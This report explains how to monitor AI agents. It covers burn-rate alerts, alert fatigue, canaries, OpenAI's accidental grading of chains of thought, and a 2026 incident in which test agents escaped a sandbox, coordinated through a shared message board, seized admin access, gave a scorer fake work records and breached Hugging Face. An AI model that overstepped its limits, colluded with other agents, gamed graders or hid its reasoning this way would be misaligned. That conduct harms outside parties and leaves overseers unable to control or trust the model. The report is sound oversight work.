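The simplest alert would fire whenever the denial rate over the last ten minutes exceeded 0.1%. Google calculates that such an alert could fire 144 times a day while the service still met its target. The company's agents take about 231 actions in ten minutes, so a single denial would set it off. Agents that exactly met the target would produce 33 denials a day, and almost every one could trigger an alert.

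### Long and short windows

With a longer window, isolated denials don't set off the alert, but the alert takes a long time to clear. With a 36-hour window, a total failure sets off Google's example alert in about two minutes, and the alert keeps firing for the next 36 hours even if engineers fix the fault at once. During that time, engineers can't tell from the alert whether the problem is still happening.

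Google therefore measures the burn rate over two windows and fires the alert only when the rate exceeds the threshold in both. The long window shows that the failures have used a meaningful part of the budget, and the short window, one-twelfth as long, shows that they are continuing. In Google's example, the long window is one hour and 15% of requests fail for ten minutes. The burn rate passes the threshold immediately in the short window and after five minutes in the long one, which triggers the alert. The alert stops five minutes after the failures do, whereas with the one-hour window alone it would have continued for an hour.

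| Burn rate | Long window | Short window | Budget used when the alert fires | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4 | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 2% | Page |
| 6 | 6 hours | 30 minutes | 5% | Page |
| 3 | 24 hours | 2 hours | 10% | Ticket |
| 1 | 3 days | 6 hours | 10% | Ticket |

A ticket is a task that someone picks up on the next working day. The choice between a page and a ticket depends on how long the budget will last, which is 50 hours at a burn rate of 14.4 and ten days at a burn rate of 3. Using a page in the second row is debatable, because a burn rate of 6 leaves five days, and Google accepts that some busy services may prefer a ticket there.

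Several thresholds are necessary because each one misses some problems. If the only alert fired at a burn rate of 36, a steady burn rate of 35 would use the whole month's budget in 20.5 hours without alerting anyone. These numbers are starting points. Google's *How to alert on SLOs* says that no setting can achieve perfect precision, perfect recall and instant detection without overwhelming people with alerts.

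### Why denied actions are harder to budget than failed requests

A failed web request is bad for the customer who made it, but a denied action may be a near-miss or a mistake by the policy check. In Anthropic's test, Claude Code's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of tool calls. Against an allowance of 0.1%, those mistakes alone would produce a burn rate of 4. Both ticket alerts would fire permanently, neither page would fire, and the budget would run out in seven and a half days even if no agent misbehaved.

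The company could raise its allowance to 0.5%. A burn rate of 14.4 would then mean 100 denials an hour, and one badly behaved agent could easily stay below that. The company could instead count only the denials that a reviewer has judged correct, which would remove most of the noise but delay the warning until the review is done.

A rate for the whole fleet also doesn't show which agents produced the denials. Twenty denials in an hour could come from twenty agents that each made one mistake, or from one agent that tried twenty ways of sending the same file. This matters less for websites, where one failed request is usually much like another. For agents, the company also needs to count denials for each run.

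Claude Code counts denials, and after three in a row, or 20 in one session, it stops the agent and asks the user to decide. If no user is present, it ends the run. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, three mistaken denials in a row would occur in roughly one in 160,000 sessions of 100 calls, if the mistakes were independent. They probably aren't, because an agent tends to try something similar after a mistaken block. The limit of 20 works less well for long runs, because a session of 5,000 calls would average 20 false blocks, enough to reach the limit without any correct denials.

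When traffic is low, a single failure can trigger an alert. Google describes a service with ten requests an hour, where one failure makes the hourly failure rate 10% and uses 13.9% of the monthly error budget. (The chapter gives the burn rate as 1,000, but 10% divided by the allowed 0.1% is 100, and only 100 fits the 13.9%.) The same alert on an agent that takes ten actions an hour would page someone at the first denial. Google suggests pooling several small services, but the combined figures may then hide a complete failure of one of them.

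A denial target is also easy to meet for bad reasons. A team can lower the denial rate by deleting rules from the policy check, and the rate falls if agents find a route that the check doesn't cover. The rate is useful for noticing a sudden change, but it would be a poor goal for the people who maintain the check.

### Signals for limits that allow no crossings

If the company tolerates no leak of its customer table, its error budget is zero, and the burn rate can't be calculated because that would mean dividing by zero. Even a tiny budget would leave little time to react. Google gives the example of a service that must work 99.999% of the time, where a total outage uses up the month's budget in 26 seconds, before many monitoring systems have collected their next measurement. Google's answer is to limit how many users a change can affect. If engineers release a faulty change to only 1% of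 users, the same budget lasts 43 minutes. A company can similarly give a new permission to a few agents first, but a single leak by one of them would still break the limit. It therefore needs warning from events that tend to happen before the limit is crossed.

Repeated denials should trigger an alert, but what the agent tried to do matters as much as the count. Anthropic's internal incident log records an agent that hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Another agent failed a safety check before a deployment and retried with an option that skips the check. Either sequence should trigger an alert the first time it happens.

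Permissions can also grow without any single event that looks alarming. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let it run shell commands without asking. Most of these rules were broad, with 5% of users allowing any command and another 43% allowing any program in a language such as Python. The share of users with rules that skip approval was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A weekly comparison between the permissions each agent has and those it has used would reveal this growth. An alert can also flag an agent that tries to obtain more access than a request calls for. In one case at Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the cloud account.

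The burn-rate method works much better for spending, because every dollar counts equally and the agent is allowed to spend up to the cap. An agent with a $3,000 monthly cap that spends $600 in three days has a burn rate of 2 and will reach the cap on day 15 if it continues at that rate. An alert based on this projection might have caught the agent that kept resubmitting jobs to expensive processors under Nvidia's skills.

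A canary is a planted resource that no legitimate task touches, such as a fake password in a configuration file or a fake customer in a database, so one contact is enough for an alert. Suppose agents touch the canary in 10% of the runs that contain a crossing and in one in 100,000 clean runs. In the earlier example of 200,000 runs with 200 crossings, the canary would produce 20 true alerts and two false ones. Its precision would be 91%, compared with 7% for the ordinary monitor, but it would miss the other 180 crossings. An untouched canary is therefore weak evidence that agents are staying within their limits, especially if they can recognise the fake.

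An agent searching a whole project for a word, or backup software, may accidentally open a canary file containing a fake password. Reading the file could therefore trigger a ticket, while an attempt to log in with the password would page someone. The service that rejects the login also keeps an independent record of the attempt.

### What studies of alert fatigue measured

Each of these signals adds alerts, and the ordinary monitor already produced 859 flags for 60 crossings. People who receive too many alerts tend to respond less carefully or not at all, which is called alert fatigue. Rabenstein's conference slides (2016) quote a Google engineering principle that an engineer can react with urgency only a few times a day. This is a rule of thumb from experience, and hospitals have collected more data on alert fatigue.

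*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 intensive-care patients over 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms, including 187 audible ones per bed per day. Nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. Even among the 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment. These figures describe the load on staff but not how staff responded to it.

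*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined how 112 primary-care clinicians responded to more than a million on-screen reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, over three and a half years. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept any one of them. Acceptance fell by another 10% with each rise of five percentage points in the share of repeated reminders. The study did not assign reminders at random, so other differences between clinicians may account for some of this. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline as the months passed, so the number and repetition of reminders may matter more than familiarity.

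People who respond slowly to most alarms may still be paying attention. *Study*, a news summary in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that researchers filmed 551 hours of care by 38 nurses at a children's hospital. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms needed action, and the adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. But the average response to the alarms that needed action took under a minute, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. The nurses evidently had other clues about which alarms were urgent, though 50 cases are too few to rely on the average. Tiredness still played a part, as response times rose by 15% with each hour of a shift, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. Someone who reviews an agent's actions remotely can't check the situation directly, as a nurse can by looking at a patient, so the alert itself should show the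 action, the data involved and the steps that led up to it.

The closest evidence from security work is a randomised experiment, *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023). Volunteers at a university, some of them students in computer security courses, played junior analysts and judged 50 alarms about suspicious logins. One group had 25 false alarms and the other had 43. Among the 51 people in the analysis, those with more false alarms took about 40% longer, and the median precision of their decisions to escalate was 0.33, compared with 0.80 in the other group.

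Most of that difference in precision comes from the different shares of true alarms. A person who escalates 80% of true alarms and 20% of false ones has a precision of 0.80 when half the alarms are true and 0.39 when only seven of 50 are. The two groups made nearly the same share of correct decisions, 75% and 76%. They did not differ significantly in how many of the true alarms they caught, but each person in the second group saw only seven, and nobody worked for more than an hour. The experiment provides good evidence that false alarms take up time, but little evidence about what happens after weeks of them.

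In Anthropic's test with 1,053 paid testers, people refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more harmless prompts. People who get through 50 prompts may be faster and less careful to begin with, so repetition may not explain the whole drop. In ordinary use, Claude Code's users approve nearly every command but reject 39% of its plans. Plans may give people more to disagree with, but users evidently don't approve everything by reflex.

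*Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers have not agreed on how to measure alarm fatigue or established how strongly it depends on the number of alarms. Even so, merging repeated alerts carries little risk for a company. If one agent receives 20 denials while trying to send the same file, one alert that lists all 20 is more useful than 20 separate alerts.

### A dashboard with one row per limit

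A dashboard lets the owners of the limits see whether the monitoring still works, even when it has raised no alerts. The example below covers 30 days at the company with 200,000 runs a year and gives a 95% interval for each crossing rate.

| Limit and owner | Rule version | Coverage | Monitor's last sign of life | Near-misses | Crossings | Oldest open alert | Last planted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
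| No customer data leaves without approval (data protection lead) | 3 | 40% of runs | 1 minute ago | 31 | 5 in 6,600 watched runs; 3 to 24 per 10,000 | 2 days | Passed 6 days ago |
| No deletions in the live database (database team) | 1 | 100% of runs | 1 minute ago | 0 | 0 in 16,400 watched runs; 0 to 2 per 10,000 | None | Passed yesterday |
| No use of administrator passwords (security team) | 2 | Unknown | 9 days ago | No data for 9 days | No data for 9 days | None | Passed 94 days ago |

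The interval in the first row accounts for the monitor's 75% recall. The interval in the second row assumes that the database records every deletion.

The number of crossings is hard to interpret without the other columns. If coverage in the first row fell to 10%, a chart of crossings alone would probably show fewer of them, which would look like an improvement. A new rule version can also make the count jump up or down. The two-day-old alert shows that the monitor worked but nobody has yet dealt with what it found.

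The third row is the most worrying, although it shows no crossings or open alerts. Many charts would draw the same flat line at zero for a crashed monitor as for a month without crossings. Burn-rate alerts can also miss lost data, because a condition such as "the denial rate is above 1.44%" can't be true when there is no rate. The dashboard should therefore label missing data in words and show it in its own colour, and the loss of data should trigger a separate alert.

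Hospital monitors already warn staff when they lose a usable signal. In the intensive-care units that Drew and colleagues studied, a noisy heart signal first produced a silent "Artifact" message. If the noise continued, the monitor stopped checking for abnormal rhythms and sounded a continuous foghorn tone, because otherwise a patient whose heart had stopped would have looked the same as a stable one. Such warnings add to the alarms staff must handle, and technical alarms of all kinds made up 31% of the total in that study. A company monitoring an AI system could show a gap in its data on the dashboard at once and page someone only if the gap lasts, say, ten minutes.

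The monitor can write a short message every minute, even when it has found nothing, to show that it is running. But it may be reading an empty file because someone moved the log. The company can test much more by planting an event. For example, it might have a test agent email an invented customer record to an outside address that the company owns, and count the test as passed only when the alert reaches the person on call.

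In Google's experience with artificial traffic, engineers can imitate only a few of the things that users do, and successful artificial requests can hide the failures that real users encounter. If the planted email always has the same format, the monitor may pass every test and still miss a customer table pasted into a web form. The company should vary the planted events and exclude them from the counts of real crossings and runs.

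### How new monitoring software took down ChatGPT

Monitoring tools can also damage the system they measure. On 11 December 2024, all of OpenAI's services failed or worked badly for more than four hours after the company installed a new telemetry service, which collects measurements from other systems. The company's post-mortem, *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024), explains how this happened.

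OpenAI runs its models on hundreds of clusters, which are groups of machines managed by Kubernetes software. In each cluster, a control plane manages the machines, while the models run in a separate data plane. The telemetry service was supposed to collect detailed measurements of the control plane. Its configuration made every machine in a cluster send resource-intensive requests to the control plane, and each request took more work in a larger cluster, so the load rose much faster than the number of machines. OpenAI had tried the service on a test cluster and seen no problem. Before the release, its engineers had checked the service's processor and memory use but not the load on the control plane.

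The failure then stayed hidden for a while. OpenAI's services find one another through DNS, a directory that depends on the control plane. Machines had stored recent DNS answers, so they kept working until those answers expired over the next 20 minutes. Meanwhile, the release continued to more clusters.

Alerts reached engineers at 3:13 pm, three minutes before customers noticed anything, and the engineers had identified the cause by 3:16. But the release continued until 3:20, and the engineers could not remove the telemetry service because they needed the control plane to do it, which was overloaded. They shrank clusters, blocked some of the requests and added control-plane servers until they could regain access. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 and the last at 7:38. For a service with a 99.9% target, a complete outage from 3:16 to 7:38 would use about six months of error budget.

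OpenAI planned to release such changes in stages while monitoring the clusters themselves, to test its defences by releasing bad changes on purpose, and to build an emergency route to the control plane.

A monitor that must approve each agent action can cause more disruption than a telemetry service, because every agent has to wait for it. If the monitor becomes overloaded, the company has to either stop its agents or let them act unchecked, and it should decide in advance which to do for each limit. Stopping them makes sense for a limit on customer data, but they can probably keep working without a check on the length of their reports. The control that stops the agents also needs a separate connection to them, because if it runs through the same overloaded service as the monitor, engineers will be locked out, as OpenAI's were.

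## A training rule broken unnoticed: OpenAI's ban on grading chains of thought

OpenAI's policy was not to reward or penalise what a model wrote in its chain of thought during reinforcement learning. In 2026 the company discovered that it had accidentally broken this policy while training several models it had already released. It seems to have had no monitor for such violations during much of its GPT-5 series. A limit with no monitor can appear to be working better than one whose monitor has crashed, because people may notice when a crashed monitor stops sending a signal.

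### Why OpenAI avoids grading chains of thought

A chain of thought helps a monitor because models often write down what they are about to do. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4o looked for reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended) during the training of what was then the company's most advanced model. A monitor that read the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only actions and outputs.

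Deducting points whenever the chain of thought contains a plan to cheat can train a model to hide its cheating. Suppose a coding attempt earns one point if it passes the tests and loses one point if the grader, the program or model that scores it, finds such a plan. Honest attempts pass 30% of the time, and cheating always passes. An honest attempt then averages 0.3 points, cheating with a written plan earns 0, and cheating with innocent-looking reasoning earns 1.

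Baker and colleagues found much the same at OpenAI in 2025. According to *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), when training penalised bad reasoning, the reward hacking continued and the reasoning looked benign. The paper also cites work in which penalising particular strings of text led models to encode their reasoning.

OpenAI's rule only forbids letting chains of thought affect the reward. It allows reading them, and the company's own monitors do so. Because the rule applies to the engineers and their training software rather than to the model, a trace of the model's actions would not show a violation. To find one, an investigator needs a log of the training software that records the text each grader received and whether the grader's score counted towards the reward.

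### What the detector found

Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, saw an early draft of OpenAI's analysis. Its *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that OpenAI discovered the problem after building a system to detect training on chains of thought automatically. A scan of earlier training runs found graders that had received the chains of thought.

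The Spanish-language news report *OpenAI detecta error en GPT-5 y descarta riesgos de seguridad inmediatos*, from SDP Noticias, lists three kinds of reward and the models they affected. OpenAI's "Instant" models answer quickly, while its "Thinking" models reason for longer.

| What the grader scored | Models | Share of training samples |
|---|---|---|
| How useful the attempt was | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Under 0.6% |
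| How useful the attempt was | GPT-5.4 mini | Under 1.5% |
| Unnecessary requests for confirmation (penalty) | GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 Instant, GPT-5.3 mini | No figure |
| Giving in to instructions planted by an attacker (penalty) | GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 Instant, GPT-5.3 mini | Under 0.3% |

GPT-5.5 was not affected. Redwood gives 1.5% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, but the news report gives that figure for GPT-5.4 mini, so one of the two may have named the wrong model.

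None of these graders was meant to judge the reasoning. But a grader that penalises needless questions might mark a model down for writing in its chain of thought that it was unsure what the user wanted, and the model could then learn to sound more confident there.

Neither account gives the date the grading began or the date OpenAI discovered it. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant in November 2025 and GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026. If OpenAI discovered the grading after the second release, as it presumably did, the grading of the first model went undetected for at least four months.

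According to SDP Noticias, the detector uses regular expressions (search patterns for text) to raise an alert when a chain of thought appears in the material used to determine a reward. It can therefore catch an error that a person checking a training run's settings would miss. The two accounts don't explain why reviewers missed this one, but they could have done so if, for example, an engineer told a grader to read "the transcript" while code elsewhere decided whether the transcript included the chain of thought. Reviewers would not have noticed the problem from the scores either, since OpenAI later found that access to the chain of thought made no easily measured difference to them.

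Pattern matching can also miss violations. If the grader read only another model's summary of the chain of thought, the detector might find none of the original text to match. OpenAI could test the detector by planting marked chains of thought in various forms and counting how many set off an alert.

After the discovery, OpenAI removed the chains of thought from the affected rewards, extended the detector and tightened its internal processes and guidance. An automatic block suits this limit better than most limits on agents, because software can inspect a grader's input before the score changes the model, and a training run can usually be paused while someone checks whether an alarm is false.

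### How OpenAI looked for damage

OpenAI then had to find out whether the affected models had learned to reveal less. Redwood's review describes several tests.

OpenAI first compared graders that were given the chain of thought with graders that were not. The two kinds agreed with each other about as often as two graders without the chain of thought whose instructions differed slightly. Any effect of the chain of thought on the rewards was therefore too small to distinguish from the effect of rewording the instructions.

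The company also tracked a monitorability score through the affected stages of training. The score comes from Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*. One model does a task, and a second model tries to answer a question about what the first one did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three kinds of question:

- whether a change that the testers made, such as adding a hint, influenced the answer
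- which steps the model took on a problem with few valid solutions
- whether the output has some measurable property, such as code that exploits a flaw in the tests

In its simplest form, the score for each test is

g-mean² = recall × (1 − false-alarm rate)

A monitor with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, because its false-alarm rate is 100%, and one that decides by coin toss scores 0.25.

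The score stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score. This is the strongest of the comparisons because it comes closest to showing the same model with and without the error. OpenAI did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Finally, OpenAI ran experiments to see how much pressure it takes to change the chain of thought. Various amounts of training failed to change the properties the researchers had chosen, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. All but one of these experiments put pressure on more samples than the accident had in any released model.

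OpenAI concluded that the grading was unlikely to have had substantial effects on monitorability.

### What Redwood accepts and what it doubts

Redwood Research mostly agrees. Its reviewer writes that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra worry about deploying these models that the news would otherwise have caused him. The tests rule out a large, easily measured effect, which would have been reasonable to fear beforehand.

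They are much weaker evidence against a small effect on something rare. Redwood asks readers to imagine that GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and that the grader gave only those attempts a worse score. Over the training run, the model might learn to stop mentioning the goal while still having it. The rest of its reasoning would not change, so the monitorability score would stay the same.

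With Redwood's share of 1.5%, such attempts would make up 1.5 in every 100,000. (The review gives 1.5 in 10,000, but 0.1% of 1.5% is ten times smaller.) Even this small share can amount to a lot of text because these training runs are enormous. In the review's hypothetical run of ten trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, the attempts would contain about 150 million tokens.

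The comparison between graders can't rule out this scenario. Redwood suggests that two graders with slightly different instructions might disagree 3% of the time anyway, which would make a further 1% of disagreement caused by the chain of thought hard to detect.

A faint influence can still add up over a long training run. Redwood assumes that the effect is proportional. If the chain of thought accounts for one ten-thousandth of the usual variation in reward, training on 100 million attempts would change the chain of thought about as much as training on 10,000 attempts in which it accounts for all the variation. Simple theory supports this rule when each training step is small, and the reviewer knows of no strong evidence against it, but he notes that the teams who train frontier models probably know much more.

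OpenAI's experiments partly address this point, since most of them applied pressure to more samples than the accident did. Redwood finds them compelling for the properties they measured, but objects that a model might learn to stop mentioning a rare goal much faster, or much more slowly, than it learns to sound confident. Redwood would like OpenAI to repeat the experiments with properties closer to the one Redwood is worried about.

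Redwood thinks there is perhaps a 3% chance that the grading taught these models to leave signs of power-seeking goals, or something similarly concerning, out of their chains of thought. Even if it did, Redwood expects the chain of thought would probably still reveal an attempt to do damage. The main loss would be evidence that the model had such goals, and later models trained on its outputs could pick up the problem.

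Whether the analysis is convincing depends on how much one trusts OpenAI. The reviewer finds it very reasonable if he assumes that the missing details are favourable, but "absolutely not convincing" if he assumes that the company selected its evidence to persuade readers. One missing detail is the total amount of training, which matters a great deal to his argument and which OpenAI treats as commercially sensitive.

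Redwood had struggled to assess key claims in the draft of OpenAI's post, so OpenAI staff added answers to all of Redwood's most important questions. They told the reviewer that they thought his scenario was unlikely but could not share their reasons. OpenAI may well have read enough attempts to know that its models mentioned such goals in fewer than one in a thousand, but nobody outside the company can check this.

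Redwood wants outside review of this kind to become normal, so that someone independent judges whether a company's evidence supports its claims about risk. It also asks for a measurement of the average difference in reward between graders with and without access to the chain of thought, divided by the standard deviation of the reward. This would be more informative than a rate of agreement, which does not show how much of the reward depends on the chain of thought. More broadly, Redwood asks companies to reliably prevent such mistakes before they affect several frontier models, because a similar mistake could be far more serious with more dangerous systems.

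### Why a clean record proved nothing

Before the detector existed, OpenAI's records could have shown no violations whether or not the company followed its rule. How much a clean record proves depends on a ratio:

chance of a clean record if OpenAI kept the rule ÷ chance of a clean record if it broke the rule

If nothing checks the graders' inputs, the record will almost certainly be clean whether or not a violation occurred, so a clean record should leave an observer no more confident than before that the rule was followed. If a detector with 90% recall had checked every run, a single violation would have had only a 10% chance of leaving the record clean. A clean record would then have been about 10 times as likely with no violation as with one.

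Before OpenAI's violations were known, Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* praised OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" where Anthropic had failed. Redwood had some grounds for this, since OpenAI's models seemed quite willing to describe their intent to misbehave, and Redwood had heard that staff were working hard to keep chains of thought out of training. But the models' openness showed only that the rule had not failed badly enough to silence them, and the staff's efforts did not show whether graders were receiving chains of thought.

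Anthropic made a similar mistake on a larger scale, exposing chains of thought to the reward process in about 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood notes that Anthropic did not rely much on chains of thought in its risk report and may have been less careful about them than about the main parts of its safety plan. OpenAI made its mistake even though it treats monitorability as a core research goal.

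It is very hard for outsiders to check whether a developer has followed such a rule. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) note that outsiders often cannot verify how much pressure training put on the chain of thought, and that companies are reluctant to disclose their training methods. They propose that developers report mainly on results, such as how well monitors detect harmful behaviour and how much the chain of thought helps them. Those results may show that monitoring has become less effective, but not whether a broken training rule was the cause.

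### The missing comparison

Late discovery also makes the cause harder to establish. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported in March 2026 that GPT-5.4 Thinking was the first model whose system card included a score for how well it could deliberately steer its chain of thought. Reasoning models almost always failed at this, which OpenAI called encouraging. The measurement is still valid, but readers at the time had no reason to suspect that graders had seen some of the model's chains of thought.

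OpenAI has since added results from its full set of monitorability tests to the system cards of GPT-5.4 Thinking and three earlier models, including GPT-5.2 Thinking, which is not on the list of affected models. Comparing GPT-5.4 Thinking with GPT-5.2 Thinking may not isolate the effect of the grading, because the two probably differ in many other ways that could raise or lower the score. An unrelated improvement could easily mask a small harm from the grading. If an alert had arrived on the first day of the faulty training, engineers could have saved a copy of the model, corrected the grader and continued from there. They could also have let a small copy of the faulty run continue for comparison.

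A chain of thought can become harder to monitor even when nobody grades it. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models on three tasks with rewards based only on the final output. They trained one version of each model with a correct reward and another with a flawed one, such as a reward for exceeding the word limit stated in the task. The models with flawed rewards exploited them in 87% of test attempts on average, compared with 5% for the others, and a monitor reading the chain of thought flagged only 18% of these exploits. On the length task, models wrote up to three times the permitted number of words while their reasoning was mostly about staying within the limit.

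These rewards contradicted the instructions far more consistently than a company's rewards are likely to, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But the experiment shows that a company could follow OpenAI's rule perfectly and still end up with misleading chains of thought. Redwood similarly thinks that, at OpenAI, rewards on outputs and training on text from earlier models could easily matter more than the accidental grading, and it warns against focusing too much on this one rule. There is some evidence that training on text from other models has an effect. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which models became better at controlling their chains of thought after training on chains of thought from a model that was already good at this.

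GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows why a reliable record of training matters. OpenAI reports that the model is much harder to monitor than earlier ones, mostly because its chains of thought are shorter and less informative. The model is also much better at controlling its reasoning. When told to follow a rule about that reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters, it did so in 60.9% of chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

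OpenAI is still investigating the cause. It is "fairly confident" that there was no significant direct grading of Astra's chains of thought, but that confidence can be no more reliable than its check of what the graders received. If the detector covers every reward and misses few cases, OpenAI can treat accidental grading as an unlikely cause and investigate others.

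## The Hugging Face incident: alerts that did not stop the agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test left their isolated environment and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and took credentials and private code. Before the incident, OpenAI's staff had received several warnings and investigated some of them, unlike with the grading of chains of thought, which OpenAI missed because nothing was checking for it.

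The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit a given software flaw. Most of what is publicly known about the warnings comes from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. Nearly all the warnings involved Artifactory, a service that supplied the agents with software packages. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they found that they could leave notes for each other in this shared service, creating what OpenAI calls a message board.

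### What OpenAI saw and what it did

The last column of the table counts the time until 17:37 UTC on 19 July, when OpenAI began to stop the ExploitGym runs.

| Date | What the signal showed | Who received it | What followed | Time until the shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | An internal team | OpenAI describes no response | 54 days |
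| 27 June | A sweep of network ports, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents | On-call response staff | They advised that the run need not stop | 22 days |
| 4–5 July | An Artifactory outage, then an alert; agents had administrator access | Incident responders | They took Artifactory offline and rebuilt it; tests resumed on 7 July | 14 days |
| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet and entered Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI, as far as its report shows | The runs continued | Almost 12 days |
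| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by AI agents | The public, including OpenAI | OpenAI asked on 17 July whether its own data was affected | 3 days |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | Unusual identity-related calls by Artifactory accounts | Incident responders | They began to stop the runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | Responders at both companies | They linked the two cases, and OpenAI blocked ExploitGym | – |

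The detection delay depends on which limit was crossed. The agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, and OpenAI made the connection about nine days later, on 20 July. For the ban on internet access, the delay is less clear. Agents first used Artifactory to get around the ban on 26 May, and the internal team noticed at about the same time. If that team had the power to stop the runs, detection was quick and the response failed; otherwise, the delay lasted until someone with that power found out. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the message board on 5 and 6 July, about six weeks later.

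The delay on 19 July was much shorter, at five and a half hours, but the agents did a lot in that time. By 14:43 they had stolen access tokens and were reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. By 15:59 they had full control of a machine outside their container, and at 16:48 one of them created a new administrator account. Responders deleted the account eight hours later.

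### Activity that no monitor read

OpenAI's report mentions no alert between 8 and 13 July. The company already had monitors that read agents' chains of thought, but it had focused them mainly on its staff's use of coding agents and less on research work such as training and evaluation. It had also switched off the safeguards it uses in its products, because the test was meant to measure what the models could do without them.

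The agents' unread chains of thought were unusually plain. Researchers from METR, which evaluates the risks of AI models, and from Redwood Research later examined many of them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) quotes an agent that wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Others wrote openly about giving the test's automatic scorer a fake record of their work. A monitor that read such text would probably have raised an alarm. OpenAI states that the chain-of-thought monitoring it had deployed by late August would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

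Missing coverage may not be the only reason that events that week raised no alert. The tool that raised the June alert monitors networks and accounts, so it did not depend on anyone reading chains of thought. On 9 July an agent took full control of the virtual machine that held its test environment, and OpenAI's network controls blocked its attempt to reach the internet before it found another way out. If the tool received those events and didn't flag them, its recall was too low, but if it never received them, this was another gap in coverage.

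Three attempts to reach outside addresses had also failed on 6 July, less than 12 hours after the rebuilt Artifactory came online. The event table that OpenAI compiled afterwards includes these near-misses, but nothing in its report suggests that they alerted anyone at the time. An alert on refused connections might have warned OpenAI a day and a half before the agents got through on 8 July.

### Alerts that people read

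The alert of 27 June was good. Staff traced the port sweep, a search for network services that accept connections, to ExploitGym, and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. They then advised that the run did not need to stop. This was a failure of escalation, because the activity continued even though the alert had reached people who understood much of what it meant.

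OpenAI doesn't give the reason for that advice. One plausible reason is that a port sweep looks normal in a test of hacking skills, whereas the same alert about an agent preparing sales summaries would probably have caused alarm. The message board was harder to explain this way, since nothing in the test required separate runs to contact each other.

The staff also seem to have missed the most serious part, which was that agents had obtained administrator access to Artifactory on the evening of 26 June. Responders found out nine days later, on 5 July, because the agents had used the service so heavily that it stopped working. Agents that used it less might have kept their access for longer.

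OpenAI did much more on 5 July, when responders took the service offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt version running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Wijk and colleagues report that the new experiments launched at least tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for days.

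At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, 47 hours after the rebuild, agents reached the internet again. They later got further by exploiting previously unknown flaws. The responders had repaired the service competently, but they had treated the break-in mainly as a fault in Artifactory. The models had spent weeks looking for such faults and were likely to look for another. It therefore matters who has the authority to keep a test switched off until someone has explained the agents' behaviour, and OpenAI now acknowledges that it needs to make this clearer.

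### Signals that nobody joined

By 6 July, OpenAI had received three warnings about agents misusing the same service. The May observation and the June investigation had both identified a message board, and the July investigation had found a break-in. As far as the report shows, nobody correlated the warnings and treated them as one serious case.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose that staff initially put the odds that agents are systematically escaping their limits at 1 to 20. Suppose also that each warning is three times as likely if they are escaping as it is in an ordinary hacking test. One warning raises the odds to 3 to 20, a probability of 13%. For someone who has all three:

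odds = (1 ÷ 20) × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ÷ 20

That is a probability of 57%. Someone who had all three warnings would think an escape more likely than not, even though three people with one warning each could all reasonably let the test continue. The calculation treats the warnings as independent, which likely overstates their combined weight because they all concern one service. Even so, the second and third warnings should have counted for more than either would have alone.

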